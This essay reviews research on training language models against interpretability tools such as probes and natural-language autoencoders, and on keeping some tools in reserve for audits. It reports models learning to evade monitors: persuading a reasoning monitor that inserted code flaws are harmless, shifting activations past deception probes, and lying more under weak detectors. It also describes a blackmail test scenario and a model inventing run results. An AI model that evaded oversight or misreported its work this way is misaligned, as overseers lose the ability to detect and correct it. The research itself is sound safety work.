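Reinforcement learning can find this policy because the model keeps writing new responses and learns which ones succeed. If the preference labels cover only responses written in advance, the model can learn only from omissions already in those responses. A strong penalty for moving away from the original model also makes an occasional omission less likely to become a habit. Both safeguards limit how far training can exploit the detector's blind spot, but removing the blind spot requires a better detector.

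### Checking the gain with a second tool

*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) used probes to make models describe their reasoning more accurately. The researchers gave three models three kinds of problem: questions that require an intermediate fact, multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, and multiplication of two-digit numbers. For each answer, a probe estimated whether the model had used a certain strategy internally, such as adding the partial products it had written down. The researchers compared this estimate with what the model claimed in its written reasoning, and gave each model an agreement score between 0 and 1. The initial scores were between 0.45 and 0.76.

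Hong and colleagues trained each model in three ways. One fine-tuned the model only on responses whose reasoning agreed with the probe. The others used DPO and reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers plus a reward for agreement. Because the probe supplied both the training signal and the agreement score, a rise in agreement could be overfitting to the probe. They therefore measured agreement again with a different tool for each problem.

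For the questions with an intermediate fact, the second tool translated activations into words. It read the same kind of activations as the probe, so it could share some of the probe's errors. For the hints, the second tool measured behaviour by checking whether adding the hint changed the model's answer. For multiplication, it examined which earlier tokens the model used when it wrote the sum.

Hong and colleagues say that the two sets of gains track each other closely. Averaging their reported results gives a more mixed picture:

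| Results averaged | Gain measured by the probe | Gain measured by the second tool |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 combinations of model, problem and training method | 0.079 | 0.063 |
| For each model and problem, the method that did best by the probe | 0.137 | 0.072 |

Across all 27 combinations, about four-fifths of the gain also shows up with the second tool, so most of it does not depend on the probe. For the methods a developer would choose by looking at the probe, only about half of the gain shows up with the second tool.

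Picking the best of three methods explains a little of that difference, since the scores usually vary by 0.01 or 0.02. Overfitting to the probe could explain more, although the second tools may also be less sensitive. The choice of tool can change which method looks best. When Gemma 2 answered questions with an intermediate fact, the probe measured a gain in agreement of 0.241 from fine-tuning on the filtered responses and 0.103 from DPO. With the second tool, the gains were 0.066 and 0.077, respectively.

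Hong and colleagues also tested the models' reasoning on multiplication problems by replacing the partial products with wrong numbers while the model was writing. If the model adds up the numbers it has written, its answer should change. Among the problems where agreement had improved, the answer changed 29% of the time before training and 72% afterwards, averaged across the three models. They had used the probe to help choose those problems, and the change across the whole test set was smaller. Even so, training that only improved the probe's score would not be expected to make the model's answers depend more on the numbers it wrote.

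## Letting interpretability findings shape the evaluation

A team can also use what it learns about a model's internals to change the test. The score can then move while the model stays the same. There are four main ways to do this:

| Change to the test | What the team gains | What becomes circular |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the items on which an internal feature fires | More examples of a rare or worrying condition | Comparing that model with others on those items |
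| Rewrite prompts until an internal signal of "this is a test" falls | Behaviour closer to that in ordinary use | Citing the low signal as proof that the prompts are realistic |
| Suppress that signal while the test runs | An estimate of behaviour when the model doesn't suspect a test | Citing the low signal as proof that the suspicion has gone |
| Drop items that an explanation shows to be solvable by a shortcut | A score closer to the intended skill | Citing the model's lower score as proof that it relied on shortcuts |

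### Choosing items by one model's weaknesses

Suppose models A and B each solve 70% of 1,000 items, and their failures are independent. If a team keeps only the 300 items that A failed, A scores 0% on the new test and B scores about 70%, even though the two models did equally well on the full set.

An internal signal is a less precise filter. Suppose a feature in A fires on a share h of the items A fails and a share f of the items A solves. On the items where it fires, A's score is 0.7f / (0.7f + 0.3h), and B's is still 70%:

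| Filter | Items kept | A's score | B's score | False lead for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's failures themselves | 300 | 0% | 70% | 70 points |
| Good signal (h = 0.8, f = 0.2) | 380 | 37% | 70% | 33 points |
| Weak signal (h = 0.6, f = 0.4) | 460 | 61% | 70% | 9 points |
| Useless signal (h = f = 0.5) | 500 | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

Even the weak signal produces a gap of nearly three standard errors, so a significance test would not reveal the selection bias. Real models share many of their failures, which makes the gap smaller. If A's and B's failures had a correlation of 0.5, B would solve only 35% of the items that A failed.

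Testing a third model that played no part in the selection can show whether the kept items are harder in general. If it solves 70% of all the items and 70% of the kept ones, the kept items are not harder in general, and A's low score comes from the filter. The third model should not be closely related to A, because related models tend to fail on the same items.

A fresh, unfiltered sample also reveals the problem, since A and B would both score about 70% on it. Filtering it with the same feature would bring the gap back, because the feature would again select items that are hard for A. A team that wants difficult items can instead keep every item that at least one model failed. In this example, that leaves 510 items, and each model solves 41% of them. If the team only wants to know how A behaves when the feature fires, the original filter is fine.

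Benchmark designers met this problem before anyone chose items by internal features. *Adversarial filtering* builds a test from items or answer options that a chosen model gets wrong. SWAG, a 2018 test of choosing the most likely continuation of a scene, used it to remove wrong answers that could be identified by their style. Within months, the language model BERT came close to human accuracy on SWAG, and the designers then built a successor, HellaSwag, using BERT as the filter. The best models of the time scored below 48% on HellaSwag, while people scored above 95%. The human scores show that the questions were answerable, but not how much of the drop in model scores was specific to models like BERT.

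ImageNet-A is a set of photographs that one standard image classifier got wrong. A different classifier of a similar type got only about 2% of them right, so the failures were not specific to the first model. But that result is only weak evidence about models built differently.

Dropping shortcut items can be just as one-sided. Suppose a team reads explanations of A's 700 correct answers and drops the 100 items where A seems to rely on a shortcut. A now solves 600 of 900 items, or 67%, while B, whose answers nobody inspected, still solves about 70%. The team could inspect both models' answers, including the wrong ones. It would be better to edit the suspected shortcut out of each item and check whether the answer changes.

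### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* means that a model represents that it is being tested, whether or not it mentions this in its output. It matters because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that this language model called out or refused suspicious scenarios in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. Anthropic adds that models rarely take harmful actions when they say they are being evaluated.

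In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together to find cases that a model doesn't mention. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards texts that allow an accurate reconstruction. The trained natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

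This training does not require the text to be true, and NLA explanations often contain false details. The researchers therefore look for themes and trust a claim more if it recurs across several tokens.

Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used NLAs. In one test, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

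To measure test awareness more broadly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from each transcript and had a grader model read the NLA explanation for each. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if any explanation referred to a test. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. Two of 50 real coding sessions (4%) also met the criterion, and both were about designing evaluations.

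Small error rates have a large effect on this measure because a transcript counts as aware if any one of its 50 explanations is flagged. The grader agreed with the researchers on 97% of 186 hand-graded explanations. If the other 3% were all independent false alarms, 78% of unaware transcripts would count as aware. The coding sessions show that false alarms are much rarer in practice. But there were only 50 sessions, so the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, and an evaluation with a rate just above 5% is not clearly different from ordinary use.

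Nobody can observe directly whether the model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the NLA rate moved as expected in three situations:

- It was higher on evaluations than in real use, including real conversations flagged as harmful.
- On six evaluations, it rose when they steered the model towards a "testing" direction and fell when they steered away from it.
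- On 11 evaluations, it was the same or lower after they had made the prompts more realistic, though several of the differences were within noise.

The steering result is the weakest of these. Steering adds a "testing" direction to the activations that the NLA reads, so the NLA could report that direction correctly even if its ordinary readings were wrong.

Other findings from the audit had more independent support. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and NLA explanations referred to Russian well before the model wrote any. The team then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. In another case, the model ignored a tool's wrong answer to a sum and reported the right one. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had already worked out the answer. Attribution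 graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature affects an output, supported this.

### Making a test look real

A team that edits prompts to make them more realistic needs a way to judge realism other than the signal that guided the edits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude to make the prompts more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone in a lab. They used a separate Claude grader to judge realism, and it often rated the new versions more realistic. They also checked some by hand to make sure the task hadn't changed. They used the NLA to measure the result rather than to decide when to stop editing.

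Versions of Claude wrote the edits, graded them and took the tests, so the same error about what real users write may affect all three steps. Human raters or a blind comparison with real conversations would be a more independent check.

A team that kept rewriting prompts until the NLA rate fell would have much weaker evidence. Suppose it writes ten equally realistic versions, each with a true NLA rate of 20%, and measures each on 50 transcripts. The lowest measured rate will be about 11% on average, so awareness will seem to have nearly halved. This error is a form of adaptive reuse, and testing the chosen version again on new transcripts would correct it. The new test would not show whether the edits had removed the model's suspicion or only the wording that the NLA picks up.

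For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic filtered the auditor's messages with a separate model that read only text and rejected messages that hinted at a test more than the scenario required. Without the filter, the score for written evaluation awareness was about 25% higher.

### Suppressing the signal during the test

Anthropic used internal signals to change how it ran some of the Sonnet 4.5 tests. Features related to fake or fictional content had become more active on alignment tests during training. The researchers reran the tests while suppressing these features and others they linked to evaluation awareness, using 14 directions, one at a time. Without suppression, the model took no misaligned actions on 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, and it mentioned being tested over 80% of the time. Suppressing each direction reduced those mentions, and suppressing some of them raised the rate of misaligned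 actions, to a maximum of 8–9%.

This is not circular, because the outcome was the model's behaviour rather than how active the features were. But the maximum was taken from 14 results on the same 100 prompts, and the researchers had tuned the steering strength to maximise visible effects. If every direction had a true rate of 3%, the highest result would typically be about 6%.

Suppressing ten random features caused no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that the effect was not just damage from steering in general. However, Anthropic matched the strength of this control only to the ten directions from SAE features, not to the four from pairs of prompts.

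The effect also varied between tests. Misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent on 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero on scenarios about financial crime. Sonnet 4, an earlier model, took misaligned actions in about 11% of the tempting scenarios and over 40% of the research ones. Evaluation awareness can therefore explain only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement.

Suppression had a similar effect on Opus 4.6, according to the system card passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Cooperation with misuse rose modestly, and other results changed little. The card gives two possible explanations. The model may be less safe in real use than in tests, or it may recognise misuse partly by suspecting a test, which it would also do with real users. The NLA measurements are some evidence against the second explanation, because references to testing were rare even in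 real conversations flagged as harmful.

Another approach is to leave the test unchanged and exclude the transcripts where the signal appears. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives an internal awareness rate of about 29% and suggests that behaviour in the other 71% of scenarios is more reliable. That may be true, but this approach also uses an internal signal to select test items. The most extreme scenarios are probably the easiest to recognise as tests, so the remaining ones may simply be milder.

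### Explanations checked by experiment

The Anthropic project CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) turns explanations into predictions that researchers can check. In one example from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a model was asked to explain code containing a function, randomNum(max, min), that returns values from 2 to 11 for the inputs 10 and 2. The model got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed max and min to "a" and "b", it got the range wrong in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused the error.

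CHIVE finds such cases automatically:

1. Run the model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. Have another model look for unexpected behaviour and write a yes-or-no question that detects it. The question then stays fixed.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, run the model again after each edit and measure how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have a judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and keep the investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

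The evaluation uses claims that a particular edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, so the evaluation doesn't treat the explanation as the truth. The model that describes each edit isn't given the result.

Choosing large measured changes favours those that are large partly by chance, because the difference between two rates from 30 responses each has a standard error of up to about 13 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues therefore had an agent repeat each edit, and kept the roughly 90% of claims that held up. They also dropped claims with vague causes or with edits that changed several things at once, though including these did not alter the main result.

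They then gave a predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, the original transcript and one claim, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the tested model's activations. The tools were an NLA, a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. These are the AUCs on 1,294 claims about the model Gemma-3-27B:

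| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini much worse. More tool calls, more tokens and automated prompt tuning made no difference. The result is more credible because several of the researchers had helped develop NLAs or activation oracles.

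CHIVE was more successful as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on about 37,000 and 40,000 claims about their own behaviour, then tested them on a kind of problem that was not in the training data. Each model saw one of its own answers to a prompt containing a hint, and had to say whether removing the hint would change the answer. Their reported error rates imply these accuracies, where guessing would give 50%:

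| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 with the same transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, cue in an exam question | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, cue in an exam question | 59% | 72% | 80% |

The models also improved on claims from new investigations, including some based on prompts from an automated safety-testing tool. Their AUCs on these claims were within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's.

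To test whether the models had learned to examine their own internal processes, Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, and vice versa. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. The training had taught them how a particular model tends to behave, which they could learn without examining their own internal processes.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight (2026)* later used CHIVE to supply data, running it on two separate sets of 2,000 prompts and again withholding the results from the model that described the edits.

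### Why every test of a tool needs a baseline without it

Opus 4.8 reached an AUC of 0.808 with an NLA, but the transcript-only row shows that it did so by reading the transcript. Without that row, the score would look like strong evidence for NLAs. The comparison has to use the same predictor, items and instructions, because a stronger predictor or an easier set of items would raise the score with or without the tool.

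The NLA outputs contained some relevant information. A judge found clues supporting the claim for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30% of those that didn't. But most of this information was already visible in the transcript, so adding the clues to the transcript-only predictions improved the AUC by just 0.001. The judge found a statement that one thing caused another in the outputs for only 3 of 479 true claims. The outputs also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect, which raised its accuracy on false claims from 74% to 81% but lowered it on true ones from 73% to 63%.

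A common defence of such tools is that they suggest hypotheses for researchers to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues ran a baseline for this use too, describing four puzzling behaviours from the NLA paper to two older Claude models and asking for likely causes. In each case, at least 60% of the attempts included the NLA's explanation among the first three guesses. The comparison may favour the Claude models, because the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers. Researchers would also have more to check with three guesses than with one.

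The same kind of baseline can show that a tool works. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents investigate a model secretly trained to exploit flaws in its reward system. Agents with an NLA found the underlying cause more often than agents without one, and could do so without seeing the training data. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training of this kind leaves unusual content in the activations that is not in the prompt, whereas the causes of ordinary behaviour usually are.

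In a blog post about CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues say that most case studies in system cards lack a transcript-only comparison. In *Anthropic's System Card (2026)* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published 11 days later, an investigator model used an NLA to look for differences between what the tested model represented and what it wrote. The investigator mostly read transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, and Anthropic reports no run of the same investigator without the NLA, so readers can't tell how much the NLA added.

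In one example, the model wrote that a game strategy had won "in my runs", and the NLA indicated that the model had never run anything. A reader could infer this from the transcript, because the model could not run code in that session. The NLA adds evidence only that the model *knew* the result was invented. In another example, the model gave a user sensible emotional support over many simulated months, while the NLA described the conversation as a graded exercise. Neither the prompts nor the replies mentioned grading, so the NLA may have added more here. But an investigator with only the transcript might also have guessed that such a long, tidy conversation was a test, and running such a test would have taken little extra work.

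## Keeping an interpretability tool in reserve for the final check

A tool that developers use to guide training may no longer be a fair judge of the result. One proposed remedy is to treat interpretability tools like test data and keep some of them out of training altogether. The argument has three steps:

1. Training a model on a tool's readings may teach it to produce good readings without behaving better, which spoils the tool as a check.
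2. Developers need at least one unspoiled tool, because a deceptive model could behave well whenever they test it.
3. They should therefore reserve some tools for judging models and never train on them.

In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz popularized a strict version of this rule by calling the practice "the most forbidden technique". Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes the full rule, under which developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method the model used to reach it or on any technique for examining that method.

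In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares interpretability to a test set for alignment (whether a model pursues what its developers intend) and ordinary training methods to the training set. He concludes that developers should be "very hesitant" to train production models on features or circuits. He also advises against consulting interpretability tools too often during a single production run, because each change developers make in response passes some information about the test into training, though much more slowly than training directly on features or circuits would.

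The comparison with a test set is imperfect because a developer can't easily replace an interpretability tool, whereas the hospital team could replace a used-up test set by recruiting 400 more patients.

Following the rule also requires careful procedures. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes failures to keep the chain of thought (CoT), a model's written reasoning, out of training as Anthropic had intended. Google made a similar mistake when it accidentally penalized reasoning text. A developer that reserves a tool therefore needs a way to verify that the tool's readings never reached training.

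### Discarding failures or training on them

A developer that never trains on an interpretability tool must still decide what to do when a model fails the final check. Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that discarding the model is very different from training it until it passes. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an online post from April 2026, summarises his argument.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 are aligned. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, so 90 aligned and 90 misaligned models pass. If the developer discards the failures, a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains the failures until they pass, and this training teaches them to pass without making any of them aligned, all 1,000 models pass and a passing model's chance of being aligned is 10%, the same as before the test.

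MacDermott accepts that real developers fall between these extremes, because they use earlier results to decide what to try next, but thinks this is plausibly much closer to discarding failures than to training on the test. The same numbers can be extended to the cases in between. If a share s of the misaligned failures learns to pass without becoming aligned, the chance that a passing model is aligned is

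0.09 / (0.18 + 0.81s).

| Share of misaligned failures altered to pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 9% |

(The last figure is 9% rather than 10% because the formula leaves out the ten aligned models that fail. Training those to pass as well gives 10%.)

A team can move down this table without putting the test into the loss if it responds to each failure by studying the tool's output, changing the training recipe and trying again. If each change has a 10% chance of hiding the problem from the test and no chance of fixing it, a model that passes after up to five changes has an 18% chance of being aligned. After up to ten changes, the chance is 13%. Each change looks like ordinary debugging, but together they have much the same effect as training on the test, which is the slow leak that Amodei warns about.

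It is pessimistic, however, to assume that changes never fix anything. If further training makes x of the failed models aligned and only disguises y of them, a passing model has a more than 50% chance of being aligned whenever x is larger than y. Fine-tuning against probes has produced both outcomes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found that frozen probes mostly led to disguise and updated probes to less harmful behaviour.

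Discarding failures requires training more models. Only 180 of the 1,000 models pass, so a developer would have to train between five and six models on average for each one that passes. The 50% figure also assumes that the candidates succeed or fail independently. Suppose that alignment is, with equal probability, either fairly easy, so that 19% of candidates are aligned, or hard, so that only 1% are. If the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the first ten models fail, alignment is probably hard, and an eleventh model that passes has only about a 25% chance of being aligned.

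Another objection is that aligned models may be much rarer than one in ten and the tests much worse. If 1% of candidates are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, discarding failures raises the chance that the chosen model is aligned from 1% to about 2%. MacDermott accepts this, but the argument was aimed at people who think developers who detect misalignment can only halt AI development or train against the detector. Discarding the model is a third option, even when it helps little.

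MacDermott also notes that several independent detectors could together replace one very good one. Starting from 1%, one test of the 90% kind raises the chance to 8%, two to 45%, and three to 88%. These gains depend entirely on the tests being independent.

### Whether training on a tool spoils it

Experiments have shown that training can spoil a particular probe, but they have not shown that it spoils every probe or every kind of tool. Newly fitted probes still worked after probe-based training in the September study and in the toxicity experiments by Wehner and Fritz.

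Nanda relies on this kind of distinction in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, which defends research on such methods without recommending them for the most advanced models. He argues that all training optimises some measurable stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow training on a model's behaviour but forbid training on its internals. Using internals may also make some goals easier to specify, such as having a model act for the right reasons rather than only because it knows someone is watching.

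Bronson Schoen replied that the important thing is to keep a detector out of training. If developers train on behaviour, they can still check the reasoning that led to it, and if the reasoning is suspect, they can check the internals. If they train on internals and the bad signs disappear, they have nothing left to check, and the model may have only hidden those signs.

Nanda answered that "internals" covers many techniques, which may not all fail at the same time. Nonlinear probes might keep working when linear ones fail, and a probe for one concept might keep working after training against a probe for another. That is a fair reply to a blanket ban on training on internals, but the case for such training then depends on how different tools fail, which Nanda says nobody yet knows.

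They also disagree about who has to produce the evidence. Schoen expects AI companies to treat a useful method as safe until someone proves that it teaches models to hide things, but thinks the companies should first have to show that it doesn't. Nanda thinks outside researchers could easily demonstrate any such hiding. They could do so on open models, but the results might not carry over to a company's own models and training methods.

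The property being trained probably matters as well. Nanda guesses that using a model's internals to improve its coding style would damage safety audits far less than using them to make the model safe. If so, a developer could reserve tools by subject, for example by keeping every deception probe out of training while allowing probes for verbose code.

Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about today's language models but defends a different design. He argues that the human brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. A person's belief that a friend is suffering, for example, can affect a reward that changes only the person's desires. In an AI system built this way, a tool could read the beliefs and affect the reward without training pushing the beliefs to become harder to read.

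Byrnes later added the correction that if the system happened to come up with a deceptive plan that didn't set off the tool, the reward would still reinforce it. Separation therefore removes the direct pressure to deceive the tool, but not the advantage of getting past it. Current language models have no such separation, and Byrnes presents the idea as a research direction that might fail. Reading a frozen copy of the model, as Prasad and colleagues did, also protects the activations from direct pressure, but the model can still find text that the probe misjudges.

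### Whether the tools are good enough to reserve

Keeping a tool out of training is worthwhile only if the tool can distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones. Suppose a reserved tool passes 90% of aligned models but also 60% of misaligned ones. If one candidate in ten is aligned, a pass would raise the chance that a model is aligned only from 10% to 14%.

Nanda doubts that today's tools are much use for this. He knows of no lie detector that he trusts, and he regards the interpretability results in Anthropic's system cards as experimental. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, an earlier response to Amodei's essay, he argued against expecting interpretability to provide highly reliable safeguards, though he had once expected this himself. Amodei doesn't claim in the essay that the tools are ready either. He says Anthropic's goal is to be able to detect most model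 problems reliably by 2027.

Later evidence partly supports Nanda. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained lie detectors on lies told by open models. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, the trained detectors barely beat models simply prompted to look for lies, and larger prompted models often did better.

*AuditBench* compares auditing tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it was trained not to disclose. According to a comment on the benchmark, tools that read internals mostly did no better than methods that use only prompts and responses, even though one might expect such training to favour reading internals. Natural-language autoencoders, however, have done better on at least one model with a planted fault.

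This weakens the case for reserving the current tools, but it isn't a reason to train on them. If a tool misses many misaligned models, there are many ways for a model trained against it to pass while still being misaligned. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises lie detector experiments by Cundy and Gleave that found this pattern. After reinforcement learning with a detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models lied more than 85% of the time. With a detector that caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time.

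### How much belongs in training

The April post uses results like these to argue that developers should train on some stand-ins for good behaviour, and perhaps on many. It suggests choosing detectors so that the easiest way to evade one is likely to be caught by another. It also recommends responding to misbehaviour with something more specific than a penalty. A language model could describe what went wrong, turn that into a general principle and help train the misbehaving model on it. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the aim is to repair more models without disguising more of them.

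One of its examples is an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws into code without being caught. When the researchers trained the model against a monitor that read only the finished code, it used its reasoning to design subtler flaws. When they trained it against a second monitor alone, which also read the reasoning, it learned to write reasoning that persuaded the monitor the flaw was harmless. When they trained it against both monitors together, it could no longer use its reasoning to insert more flaws without alerting the reasoning monitor.

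The post's author would prefer to keep some detectors for evaluation, but thinks it plausible that developers could train on all of them if they were diverse enough. Commenters objected strongly to this. One wrote that giving up any held-out check should count as an emergency measure, since developers use the check to tell good behaviour from well-hidden bad behaviour. The author replied that developers can also reason about which outcome a training method makes likely, and that parents don't avoid teaching their children good behaviour just so they can test it later.

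The commenters have the better argument. Cundy and Gleave could tell honesty from evasion because their dataset paired truthful responses with deceptive ones, so they knew which were lies. A developer with a new model doesn't have that information, and a reserved tool is one of the few substitutes. Reasoning about the training method can suggest whether to expect honesty or evasion, but it can't show which one occurred.

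*The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, a post from July 2026, takes a position between the two. It argues that training on one monitoring method can be worthwhile if others remain, and that the real danger is using up every reliable method. This seems a better rule than a complete ban, as long as the remaining methods still work after developers train on the first.

### Training with some tools and testing with others

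In an essay for Goodfire, its co-founder Tom McGrath suggests dividing the tools by how much compute they use. Training requires tools that use little compute, because they have to run on every example, whereas an audit happens once and can use tools that need much more. Developers might therefore train with sparse autoencoders and similar methods, and save activation oracles and automated investigators with large time budgets for the audit. McGrath calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a leading model.

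McGrath also points out that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, so they might all fail on a model that violates it. He is more hopeful about activation oracles because they can express more complicated relationships.

For this purpose, two tools are independent if their failures are uncorrelated. Among misaligned models, knowing that one tool missed a model should say nothing about whether the other will miss it. In MacDermott's example, suppose a developer accepts only models that pass two tests, each with 90% accuracy. The result depends on how strongly the tests' errors are correlated:

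| Correlation between the tests' errors | Chance that a model passing both is aligned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 63% |
| 1 | 50% |

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves a general result that covers the last row. An extra monitor helps only if it can distinguish two situations that the existing monitors together cannot. The paper also argues that when a system fully controls what a monitor receives, analysing that information more closely won't help, and overseers need a source the system can't influence. A system log that the model can't write to is one example. A probe qualifies only to the extent that the model can't shape the activations the probe reads, and training on internals might teach the model to shape them.

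Tools can share an assumption even if they work in different ways. According to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), successful deception probes all depend on the model lying, which creates a conflict between its output and what it represents as true. A model that sincerely represented a harmful action as right would produce no such conflict. Reserving five deception probes with different designs would therefore give little protection against such a model.

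Activation oracles can also fail in their own way. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to use a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without revealing it. The researchers then trained oracles on those models' activations. An oracle trained on a model with a particular secret word often became worse at detecting that word, but could still detect other words in other models.

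Keeping an oracle in reserve carries a risk whether or not the developer updates it. Training it on the final model's activations might make it miss whatever that model consistently hides. Without updates, it may be out of date, because the meaning of a model's activations drifts during training. In the September study, the direction of the updated probes turned by up to 90 degrees within 50 training steps. A developer could reduce both risks by testing the reserved oracle on copies of the final model with known secrets planted in them.

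### Measuring whether tools fail together

An experiment could test directly whether training on one tool damages the others:

1. Take models with known hidden behaviours, such as those in AuditBench, and record how often each tool detects them.
2. Train copies of the models against one of the tools.
3. Measure how much less often the behaviours occur.
4. Where a behaviour persists, measure how much worse the other tools have become at detecting it.

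A reserved tool gives weaker evidence of alignment if training against another tool has lowered its detection rate. Suppose a developer trains every candidate model to pass one tool, and the share of aligned models stays at one in ten. The developer then tests the candidates with a reserved tool that originally caught 90% of misaligned models. If it still catches 90%, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned from 10% to 50%. If it now catches only 50%, a pass raises the chance only to 17%.

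The experiment also needs a control in which copies train for just as long on an unrelated target, since any training might make the tools less accurate. The cases that survive training may also be the subtlest ones, which would have been hard to detect anyway. Comparing them with equally subtle cases from before training would help show whether training made detection harder.

No published study appears to have run this experiment across different kinds of tool. The September study comes closest, because it fitted new probes to models that were still harmful after training. But all its detectors were probes, so it can't show whether an activation oracle or an automated investigator would have continued to work as well.

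Another experiment summarised in the April post suggests why the answer may depend on how a model evades the tool. Researchers trained models on coding tasks where they could cheat, and penalised them when a deception probe responded. Some models' activations shifted so that the probe no longer responded. Others wrote justifications for the cheating. A shift in activations might evade only similar probes, but a persuasive justification could plausibly mislead a human reader, a text monitor and an interpretability tool all at once.

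### What to hold out

A tool is only one of the things that a developer can keep in reserve, and each protects against a different problem:

| Held out | Protects against | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Changes that work only on the prompts used in development | A model that has learned to satisfy a tool may do so on new prompts too |
| Behaviours | Repairs that cover only the faults the team measured | The reserved behaviours may differ from the ones that matter in use |
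| Tools | A model that satisfies the training tool without improving | The reserved tools may share its blind spots |
| Analysts | Judgements shaped by earlier results, and findings that leak back to developers | New analysts may bring the same assumptions |

Holding out behaviours means training against some forms of a problem and testing on others. A developer might train a model not to lie about facts, then test whether it conceals mistakes in its own work. If it lies less about facts but conceals mistakes as often as before, it has probably learned a narrow rule.

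Analysts should not know what earlier audits found or which tools guided training. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. The investigators had not chosen the fault, so the exercise tested whether they could discover a problem rather than confirm one they already suspected.

Developers can also keep an earlier copy of the model. *Don't You Mean the Most Conditionally Forbidden Technique?* proposes running evaluations on a version saved before any training on interpretability tools, and trusting the new version no more than the old one. The old copy can't have learned to evade those tools, so if evaluations find a fault in it, developers have reason to look for the same fault in the new version, even if the new version passes. But testing the old copy can't reveal faults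 that appeared later.

Any of these reserves loses some of its value once developers act on its findings. If a model fails the final check and the team uses the reserved tool's findings to repair it, passing a later check with the same tool is weaker evidence than passing the first time would have been. A developer who expects to make repairs therefore needs a second reserved tool or must be willing to discard the model.
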